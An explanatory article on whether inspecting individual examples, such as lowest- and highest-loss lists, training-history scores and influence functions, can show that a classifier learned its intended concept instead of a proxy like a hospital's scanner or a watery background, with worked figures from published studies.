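# Can inspecting individual examples confirm that a classifier learned the intended concept and not a proxy?

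## What would it mean to confirm that a classifier has learned the intended concept?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for a hip X-ray, or "boat" or "no boat" for a photograph. To build one, developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. The resulting rule can reproduce the labels without being the intended one, because most collections of examples contain something besides the property of interest that also predicts the label. To find out which rule a classifier has learned, developers often use sample-level debugging, which means selecting individual examples by some score and looking at them.

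### Labels, loss and gradients

Each example has a label, which is the answer attached to it, and the model learns from a set of examples called the training set. Developers keep other examples in a held-out set to measure performance on inputs the model has not seen. For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, put 70% of the patients from two hospital systems into training, 10% into a set for choosing settings and 20% into a final test set. Such a split is usually random, so the held-out examples come from the same hospitals, cameras or websites as the training examples.

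Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 of them. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every category, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%, so a low loss means the network gave a confident, correct answer.

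The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The intended concept, such as a boat or a fracture, affects this calculation only through the labels, so the classifier can learn any rule that lowers the loss.

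### Concept and proxy

The intended concept is the property the developer wants the classifier to detect. A proxy is any other property that predicts the label in the training data; papers also call it a shortcut, a spurious signal or a bias attribute. Which property is the proxy depends on the developer's purpose. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of landbird and waterbird photographs. The watery background is a proxy if the aim is to classify the bird, but the bird is the proxy if the aim is to classify the habitat. The survey also distinguishes proxies that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend their time near water) from those created by careless data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

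Finding a proxy in the training data is a reason to suspect that the model uses it, but doesn't prove that it does. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits where each digit nearly always appeared in its own colour. A network trained to name the digit reached only 50% accuracy on images where digit and colour no longer went together, compared with 96% for a network trained on images without that link. A network trained to name the colour lost almost no accuracy, staying at 99.97%. Nam and colleagues concluded that a proxy does harm when it is easier to learn than the intended concept.

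The same paper gives the example of a photo collection in which boats are the only objects that appear with water. Two yes-or-no properties make four kinds of picture:

| | Water in the picture | No water in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat** | Boat on a lake: proxy-consistent | Boat on a trailer: proxy-conflicting |
| **No boat** | Empty sea: proxy-conflicting | City street: proxy-consistent |

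The proxy and the intended concept give the same label on a proxy-consistent example and different labels on a proxy-conflicting one. A program that detects water instead of boats labels all the consistent examples correctly and all the conflicting ones incorrectly. If 99 of every 100 pictures are consistent, it scores 99% on both the training set and a randomly chosen held-out set.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. The older type, a Fisher vector classifier, recognised ships mostly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and its predictions weakened when the researchers removed the background. The other, a deep neural network pretrained on a larger photo collection, showed no such dependence. Both had learned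 from the same PASCAL pictures, so no one could have told from the pictures alone which classifier relied on the water.

### Two medical cases

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The model reached 0.78 on ordinary held-out X-rays. Models built on the same image features could also identify the scanner used (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

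The team then chose test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly similar. Matching on age and sex left the AUC at 0.76. Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls to the matching lowered it to 0.67. Once the patients also matched on hospital variables such as scanner and department, the AUC was 0.52, no better than chance. This supports the conclusion that the model used a combination of patient and hospital variables, including the scanner. Later papers often say only that the model relied on scanner type, but the experiment cannot isolate the scanner's contribution, because matching on symptoms had already evened out the fracture rate between the two most used machines.

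Pneumonia models gave a similar result a year earlier. Zech and colleagues combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, based on hospital alone, gives an AUC of 0.861. The trained model reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 at a third institution, in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it had learned something about pneumonia, but a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

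A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. That alone is weak evidence that the pneumonia model used the hospital because, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, a model may not rely on hospital or scanner information even when it can be read from the model's internal representation. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence by resampling the training data. With pneumonia equally common at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the pneumonia at Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so each Indiana figure is imprecise, but the widening gap is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital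 to predict pneumonia.

Part of the cue was a visible metal marker that technicians at each site placed in the corner of the image, and the network trained to identify the hospital responded strongly to it. But cropping out the marker would not have removed the proxy. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

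Both studies concern models that are now old, but the problem persists. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) treats the chest drain as a typical proxy for pneumothorax, the leak of air around the lung that the drain is used to treat. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols and hospital workflows among the factors that still make models fail at new sites.

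### How developers inspect examples

In sample-level debugging, the developer scores every example, sorts the examples by score, reads some from the top and some from the bottom, and judges whether what they have in common looks like the intended concept. The fastai library makes this easy with a built-in function that displays the examples with the largest or smallest losses (see *Interpretation of Predictions* in its documentation). Andrej Karpathy's widely read 2019 essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* advises scanning thousands of examples before writing any network code, then looking at the model's mistakes to understand where they come from.

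Three lists are in common use:

- The lowest-loss examples are those the model fits best. A developer reads them as the model's idea of a clear case.
- The highest-loss examples are those it fits worst. They mix real errors by the model with examples whose labels are wrong.
- The most influential examples are the training examples that did most to shape the prediction on one chosen input, the query. Influence is the change in the model's behaviour on the query if a training example were removed or reweighted, which developers usually estimate from gradients because retraining for every example would cost too much.

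No software performs the last step, which is judging. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?*, studied how data scientists come to understand a model's behaviour. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarises their account in four stages, in which people collect inputs and outputs, group them, form a hypothesis about the groups, and then assess it. Someone who looks at fifty low-loss pictures, sees fifty boats and stops there has a hypothesis but has not assessed it. In medicine, the person judging may need to be a specialist. The software in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) presents unusual samples to developers and clinicians together, who decide whether the feature behind them is medically valid.

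### Three claims that inspection might support

"We looked at the examples and they were fine" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the labels are sound, that the classifier uses (or doesn't use) a particular proxy, or that it uses no proxy at all.

Whether the labels are correct is a question about the data, and inspecting examples is a good way to answer it. In *Clean labels using your model loss*, a tutorial for the data-labelling tool Rubrix, the 100 highest-loss examples in a set of news articles all turned out to have wrong labels. Influence scores can also find wrong labels. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took a set of handwritten fours and nines and relabelled a fifth of the nines as fours. A cut-off on the influence score that caught almost 90% of the false labels flagged only 0.4% of the correct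 ones. Mislabelled chest X-rays also tended to score higher than correctly labelled ones. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) found that a training example's influence on its own loss identifies wrong labels well, but that none of the influence-based scores they tested could identify anomalous examples. Correct labels also don't remove a proxy, since every picture in the boat collection can have the right label while water still predicts "boat".

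The claim that a model uses a particular proxy is testable because it names the proxy. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take inputs that lack the suspected signal and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They add the signal and count how often the model switches to that class. They count a model as reliant if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10% of the time for every signal they test. Many models would fall between those figures because reliance comes in degrees. The pneumonia model, for example, used both the hospital and the lungs. Inspecting individual examples can suggest a proxy to test, and sometimes gives strong evidence that the model uses it.

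Confirming that a classifier has learned the intended concept means showing that it uses no proxy, including proxies nobody has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis. The model responds to a hospital tag on the X-rays, but she doesn't know that the tag matters. Showing that the model doesn't rely on the scanner, age or sex would not reveal its reliance on the tag.

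The claim that a classifier has learned the intended concept also covers inputs unlike its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape, the intended concept, would have kept working wherever the shapes appeared and whatever their size. Held-out accuracy estimates how often a classifier agrees with the concept on inputs like those it trained on, where several rules may agree equally well. If a classifier uses no proxy, its output should also follow the concept on different inputs, especially those where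 the proxy and the concept conflict, and should not change when a proxy changes but the concept does not. A fracture detector can miss faint fractures and still meet this standard, provided its mistakes are not correlated with the scanner or the department.

Test data that differ from the training data help expose a proxy only if they differ in how the proxy relates to the intended concept. Zech and colleagues warn that some proxies remain predictive across hospitals. If hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, a model that detects the tube may score well at each new hospital and still miss the emergency patient who has no tube yet. Another group's hip-fracture model, trained on Australian data, did pass a demanding test. When Badgeley and colleagues applied their matching procedure to it, its AUC stayed at 0.99 with every recorded variable balanced. That is good evidence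 that the model didn't rely on those variables, though the Australian records included fewer variables than the New York ones.

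## What do low-loss and high-loss examples show?

Sorting examples by loss takes the least extra computation of any way to debug a model using individual examples, because training already computes the losses. But a low loss doesn't show which property of the input produced the model's confident answer.

### Cross-entropy loss

The logarithmic loss from the previous section, −ln *p* for an example whose labelled category gets probability *p*, is called cross-entropy. Suppose a network sorts photographs into boats, cars and planes:

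- For a boat on a lake, it outputs 90% boat, 7% car and 3% plane. The loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11.
- For a boat on a trailer, it outputs 5% boat, 90% car and 5% plane. The loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00.

The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the labelled category, so the first loss would be 0.11 whether the network had responded to the hull or to the water.

Cross-entropy also determines how strongly each example affects training. The network computes a raw score for each category, then converts the scores to probabilities. As the raw score for the labelled category rises, the loss changes at a rate of *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that category. The rate is −0.10 for the boat on the lake and −0.95 for the boat on the trailer, so the badly fitted picture has almost ten times as strong an effect on that score during training. When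 *p* reaches 99.9%, the magnitude of the rate falls to 0.001.

### Scores built from the training history

The loss at the end of training describes each example at a single point in time. Several other scores are based on measurements of each example across epochs, which are complete passes through the training set.

The simplest method adds up each example's loss over the course of training. Angelov, Tashu and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) used it in *Difficulty Estimation in Natural Language Tasks with Action Scores*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to label short texts with one of six emotions, and summed each validation text's loss over six epochs. The texts with the lowest totals were all labeled "joy", the most common label in the training data, and several began with "I feel" followed by the name of a feeling. One of them read "i feel reassured when i listen to waldmans songs".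 The label is right, but a model that had only learned to match the word "reassured" with joy would do just as well on this text.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used two numbers per example. Confidence is the average probability of the labelled category over all *E* epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability:

μ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₑ  and  σ = √[(1/*E*) Σ (*p*ₑ − μ)²]

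If the probability is 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 over four epochs, confidence (the mean) is 0.55 and variability (the standard deviation) is about 0.30. Plotting each example's confidence against its variability gives a map with three regions. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability.

Easy, high-confidence examples make up most of the data, but training on them helps the model least on data from elsewhere. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-gap sentences that require common sense, and tested them on a separately built set. Training on the highest-confidence third gave 83.9% accuracy, a random third gave 85.6%, and the most ambiguous third gave 87.6%, which was higher than the 86.0% from training on all the data.

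In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, in which a network gets a training example wrong after having got it right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, 31.3% of the training pictures were never forgotten in any of five runs. These were easily recognisable pictures, such as a plane on a clear sky. A developer would hope to see that picture in a list of easy planes, but a detector of blue backgrounds would also get it right.

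In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (2022), Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker measured how strongly the category's raw score responded to each pixel at several points in training. To score an image, they took the standard deviation of that response over time, averaged it over the image, and compared the result with other images of the same category. Images with low scores tended to have a centred object on an uncluttered, often white background. When the researchers used only the first three epochs, the lowest-scoring apples were mostly red, which they interpreted as an early colour bias in the network. Images with high scores had the lowest error rates early in training but the highest at the end, so anyone who inspects such a ranking needs to know which stage of training it came from.

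These rankings also depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples. The original papers found good agreement between runs, with average correlations of 0.89 for forgetting counts on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.75 for confidence and variability on WinoGrande. Newer tests found weaker agreement. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.37 to 0.59 for forgetting in fine-tuned image classifiers, even with the same training images in every run. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) examines two other difficulty scores on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of about 500 training pictures each. It estimates their reliability, the share of the differences between pictures that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. Within some categories the estimate was near or below zero, so a second run would have produced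 a largely different list of hard pictures.

### How a proxy changes the loss

To see how a proxy affects these lists, researchers need data in which they know the proxy. Nam and colleagues built two such datasets. One is the coloured digits from the previous section, called Colored MNIST, with 60,000 training images. The other, Corrupted CIFAR-10, has 50,000 photographs and pairs each kind of object with a type of distortion, such as fog, frost or pixelation. They varied the share of proxy-consistent examples from 95% to 99.5%. At 99.5%, about 300 of the 60,000 digits had the "wrong" colour.

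The test set contained every combination of digit and colour in equal numbers, so a classifier that used only colour would score 10%. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and for the reweighting method described below.

| Proxy-consistent share of training data | Digits, ordinary | Digits, reweighted | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
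| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |

At 99.5%, the ordinary network scored 35.34% on the balanced digits and 28.15% on the conflicting ones alone. It had learned something about shape, but it usually classified by colour when the two conflicted.

Training on the same data did almost no harm when the researchers swapped the intended concept and the proxy. A network trained to name the distortion in the photographs scored 98.3% on balanced images, compared with 99.6% after training on data without the link between object and distortion. A network trained to name the object scored 22.7%, compared with 80.0%. As with the digits, the proxy greatly reduced accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the intended concept.

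This rule explains the results well but is hard to apply in advance, because the swap shows which property was easier only after training. Nam and colleagues also varied how distinct the proxy was. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 35% to 23% on the photographs, but stayed near 50% on the digits however much the colours varied.

The loss curves show the order in which the network learned the two properties. When the proxy was the easier property, the loss on proxy-consistent examples quickly fell almost to zero. The loss on conflicting examples rose at first because the network was becoming more confident in the wrong answer. It began to fall only after the network had nearly fitted the consistent examples. When the proxy was the harder property, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

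### Using the pattern to reweight examples

Nam and colleagues used this pattern to design a training method that needs no labels for the proxy. It trains two networks side by side, the first to rely more heavily on the proxy and the second to focus on the examples the first gets wrong.

The first network uses a modified loss, (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the correct label and *q* is set to 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*, which is 0.93 when *p* is 90% and 0.12 when *p* is 5%. The network therefore learns little from examples that contradict its early predictions, and its accuracy on the conflicting examples ends up close to chance.

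The second network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

*W* = *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the losses of the first and second networks on that example. Suppose a red digit that is usually green has a loss of 3.0 in the first network and 1.0 in the second. Its weight is 0.75. A digit in its usual colour, with losses of 0.01 and 0.10, gets a weight of 0.09.

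The exaggeration was essential. When the researchers trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on the digits at 99% fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than without the method. A network trained this way also partly learns the digits' shapes, so its losses separate the two groups less cleanly.

The method also helped on real photographs. In a collection of celebrity faces where hair colour correlated with gender, it raised hair-colour accuracy on the conflicting faces from 52.5% to 81.2%. Methods have improved since 2020. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 95.1% accuracy on the worst-performing group in a coloured-digit dataset with 1% conflicting examples. This figure isn't directly comparable with the averages in the table.

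### Why conflicting examples dominate the gradient

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) studied the mechanism in a task small enough to follow closely. Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended concept is whether their sum is odd or even, and the proxy is whether the largest number is odd or even. The sequence 3, 8, 1, 12, 5 is conflicting because its sum, 29, is odd and its largest number, 12, is even.

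The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 16,384 sequences. They measured the gradient on two held-out sets of equal size, one all consistent and one all conflicting. When 90% of the training sequences were consistent, the conflicting set produced a gradient about 9 times as large in the simplest one-layer model and about 17 times as large in a two-layer model, though the second figure varied widely between runs. The consistent sequences produced little gradient because the proxy had already brought their loss close to zero, while the model still got the conflicting ones wrong.

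Consistent sequences outnumber conflicting ones nine to one, so if training settles where the two groups' gradients cancel, each conflicting sequence must have a gradient nine times as large. Chou and Hoang therefore treat a ratio of nine as the minimum to expect from the group sizes alone. A model can produce large gradients on conflicting sequences even if it never stops using the proxy. This happened in all 30 runs of the simplest one-layer model, where accuracy on conflicting sequences never rose above 3%. In the two-layer model, 23 of 30 runs reached 100% on these sequences at some point, although some later fell back. Chou and Hoang suggest that the second layer let the network learn the correct rule while the first still encoded the proxy.

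The same two-layer model never succeeded in 30 runs when the consistent and conflicting sequences were equally common. With no useful proxy to fit first, neither group dominated the gradient. The models are tiny, the task is artificial, and the evidence for the mechanism is correlational. On one of the four tasks, a one-layer model also did better than any two-layer model. The study is better evidence about how the loss behaves than about how much imbalance a real dataset should have.

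Accuracy on consistent sequences was close to perfect both in the models that kept relying on the proxy and in those that learned the sum, so someone inspecting examples could tell the two apart only by looking at the conflicting sequences.

### What the lowest-loss examples have in common

If a classifier relies on a proxy, its lowest-loss examples may be those where the proxy best predicts the label. In the boat collection, a classifier that detects water instead of boats would have its lowest loss on boats on open water. Because these examples would all be correctly labelled boats, a developer could easily take them for proof that the model recognises boats.

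A good classifier would produce a similar list because boats on water are common. Suppose 99% of the boat pictures contain water and a model's ranking of boats has nothing to do with water. There is still about a 60% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that its top fifty pictures include no boat on land. Finding water in all fifty is therefore only weak evidence that the model learned a proxy, and the fact that they all show boats is hardly evidence that it learned the concept.

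The list can still be useful when a feature is more common in it than in the whole category. For example, a developer who sees the red apples and knows that many of the apples in the data are green or yellow has a reason to test for colour.

### Why an example can have a high loss

High-loss examples are more informative about a proxy than low-loss ones, because they should include examples where the proxy and the intended concept disagree. But an example can also have a high loss for at least three other reasons, and each requires a different response.

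| Reason | Example from the boat collection | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A boat on a lake, labelled "no boat" | Correct the label |
| Rarity | The only submarine | Collect more like it |
| Difficulty | A boat almost hidden by fog | Accept the error or get a clearer picture |
| Conflict with a proxy | A boat on a trailer | Test whether the model relies on water |

The reasons also overlap. A boat on a trailer conflicts with the proxy and is rare, and someone may have mislabelled it as well.

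Wrong labels often stand out most among high-loss examples. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the pictures the network forgot most often were those with changed labels, and it forgot every one of them at least once or never learned it. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple detector to flag probable label errors from low confidence, then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples by hand in each of two datasets. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, 76% of the flagged examples were, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. The detector was useful, but about a quarter to a third of the examples it flagged had clear, correct labels, so they must have scored as difficult for some other reason.

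Combining scores doesn't separate the reasons an example is hard. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages several scores, including forgetting counts and variance of gradients, into a single measure of hardness, which it describes as covering mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical examples.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tries to distinguish mislabelled images from difficult ones. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the categories, was not enough, because a harmless mole wrongly labelled as melanoma and a difficult but correctly labelled mole could have similar entropy. The paper therefore also tracks whether the model's predictions agree with the label during training. Predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagreed with the label throughout, while those for difficult but correctly labelled images alternated between agreeing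 and disagreeing.

A developer relying on that signal could mistake a proxy conflict for a labelling error. The predictions of Chou and Hoang's one-layer models differed from the labels of nearly all conflicting sequences for 15,000 epochs, although every label was correct. Automatically deleting examples with persistent disagreements may remove those that would have exposed the proxy. Nam and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because it gives extra weight to whatever the first network gets wrong, which would include mislabelled examples.

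### Memorised examples and held-out loss

Examples that conflict with the proxy don't always keep the highest training loss. A large network has enough parameters to memorise them individually while keeping the proxy as its general rule. Training loss then approaches zero both on these examples and on those that fit the proxy.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) examined this on Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds photographed against land or water backgrounds. In 240 of its 4,795 training photographs, the background conflicts with the type of bird. By the end of training, loss no longer distinguished these photographs from the rest, but blurring changed the predicted category for about 70% of them and for only 3.5% to 7.3% of the consistent ones. This fits the idea that the network had stored fine details of the conflicting photographs. The result comes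 from one dataset and one training run, and most of the photographs whose predicted category changed (293 of 462) were consistent ones, because there are so many more of them.

Held-out examples show the problem more directly, because the network has had no chance to memorise them. The same model classified 93.6% of waterbirds on water correctly in the test set, but only 57.3% of waterbirds on land. A developer who sorted the training photographs by final loss could have missed this gap, whereas many waterbirds on land would have been among the held-out photographs with the highest loss. To get a held-out loss for every training example, a developer can split the data into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four.

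Held-out loss helps only if the held-out set contains conflicting examples. A random set of 1,000 pictures with the same mix as the Waterbirds training data would include about 12 waterbirds on land, and loss on a collection with no boats on land would not reveal that a boat classifier relies on water. Training history is a partial alternative to held-out loss. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels in a training set and trained a network until it fit every label, including the shuffled ones. The variance-of-gradients scores of the shuffled examples still differed from those of the rest.

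### The highest-loss list changes with the training settings

The list of hard examples also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the concept. One such choice is a setting of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been large, and the setting controls how strongly it does so. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-100 at eight values of this setting, and each time collected the 10% of training pictures with the highest final loss.

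The Jaccard overlap between two of these sets is the number of pictures in both divided by the number in either. Identical sets score 1, and two random sets of this size would score about 0.05. At the lower of two learning rates, neighbouring settings scored between 0.16 and 0.29, and the two extremes scored 0.125, which means that only about 1,100 of the 5,000 pictures in each set were in both. Yet the two models at the extremes were almost equally accurate on the test set, at 77.6% and 77.1%. Someone who read one model's hard examples would have seen mostly different pictures from someone who read the other's.

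Part of this turnover may come from random variation between runs, and part from memorisation. At one extreme, the average training loss was only 0.0007, so the ranking depended on tiny differences between pictures, nearly all of which the network had fitted. The hard sets changed less on test pictures, which is another reason to prefer held-out loss.

Averaging each example's score over several training runs makes the resulting list more consistent. Toneva and colleagues found that the correlation between forgetting counts rose from 0.89 for single runs to 0.98 for totals from two separate sets of five runs. But averaging can't remove the effect of a proxy that every run learns. In Chou and Hoang's main task, all the models trained on mostly consistent data learned the proxy early, whether or not they later learned more than the proxy.

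## How are the training examples behind a prediction found?

Loss measures how well the model fits an example, but not which training examples led to a particular prediction. To find out why a network labelled a new picture (the query) "boat", a developer can rank the training pictures by their influence on that prediction, then check whether the top ones have boats in common or only water.

### Removing one example and retraining

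The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training the model again, and comparing the two models on the query. If the query's loss is 0.11 with a certain picture in the training set and 0.15 without it, the picture's influence is 0.04, and the positive sign means that it helped.

Scoring every example this way takes one training run per example plus one on the full set (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is 50,001 runs. One run per example may not be enough, because changing the random seed also changes the query's loss, which can hide the effect of a single picture. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

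### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, a technique from statistics, to modern machine learning. These functions estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from the trained model, without retraining it.

Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters, *z* for a training example, *q* for the query, and *L*(*z*, θ) for the loss on *z*. Training on *n* examples looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

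*R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ)

Call those parameters θ̂. The derivation then takes three steps.

Upweighting a training example *z* means adding a small extra weight ε to its loss, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). Each example already has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so setting ε to −1/*n* removes *z*.

**Take one Newton step.** The extra weight moves the minimum from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so

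∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. If Δ is small, the first term is approximately ∇*R*(θ̂) + *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column per parameter, whose entries give the rate at which each component of the gradient changes as each parameter increases. It describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂. Since θ̂ was a minimum, ∇*R*(θ̂) is zero. Ignoring products of two small quantities leaves *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

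Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. The same push moves them further where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply. Newton's method uses this calculation to jump to the bottom of a bowl-shaped approximation of the loss.

**Apply the chain rule.** When the parameters move by Δ, the query's loss changes by about ∇*L*(*q*, θ̂)ᵀΔ, where ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Substituting Δ and setting ε to −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removing *z*:

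change in the query's loss ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

A positive result means the loss would rise without *z*, so *z* helped. Koh and Liang define influence by adding weight to *z* instead of removing it, which reverses the sign. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) follows that definition and calls harmful examples "positively influential", so readers of a list of influential examples need to know which convention the software uses.

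The estimate can be close to the true change, as in this example with a one-parameter model. Suppose the model predicts the same number θ for every example, uses half the squared error as its loss, and trains on 100 numbers whose average is 5. Then θ̂ is 5 and the Hessian is 1. One of the training numbers is 14, so its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. The query is 6, so its gradient is 5 − 6 = −1. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will raise the query's loss by (1/100) × (−1) × (−9) = 0.09. Retraining without the 14 moves θ̂ to 4.909 and raises the loss from 0.500 to 0.595, a true change of 0.095.

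### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the average loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also assumes that training reached that point. Without these conditions, *H* may have no inverse, or the formula may describe a point that isn't a minimum.

Deep networks break the assumptions because their loss has many local minima, and developers usually stop training before the parameters reach one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual fix, which is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant, called damping, along the diagonal. The Gauss-Newton matrix is simpler than the Hessian and has no negative curvature.

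Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small neural network that had not reached a minimum of its training loss, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential training images. This result is encouraging but limited, because the network had only 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang also continued training from the existing parameters after removing each image, instead of starting again, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

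The formula also describes small changes to the training set. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole group of training examples, such as the patients from one hospital, which is the kind of group that creates a proxy.

### Reading the formula for logistic regression

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of the input by a parameter, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability. With two categories labelled +1 and −1, Koh and Liang's formula becomes a product of separate factors. In the version for removing an example, it is

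change in the query's loss ≈ (1/*n*) · *y*′*y* · (1 − *p*′) · (1 − *p*) · *x*′ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*

where *x* is the list of features, *y* is the label and *p* is the probability the model gives to that label. Letters with a prime belong to the query and letters without one to the training example.

- *y*′*y* is +1 if the two labels match and −1 if they differ.
- 1 − *p*′ is how far the model is from certainty on the query. It is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect their ranking.
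- 1 − *p* is how far the model is from certainty on the training example.
- *x*′ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x* measures how alike the two inputs are, adjusted for the rest of the data. A resemblance counts for more if few other training examples share it, because fewer examples then hold the parameters in place.

The last factor can be negative, so an example can harm the prediction for a query with the same label. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell ones from sevens and found that many of the training sevens harmed its prediction for a query seven. Without *H*⁻¹ in the formula, every training seven appeared to help.

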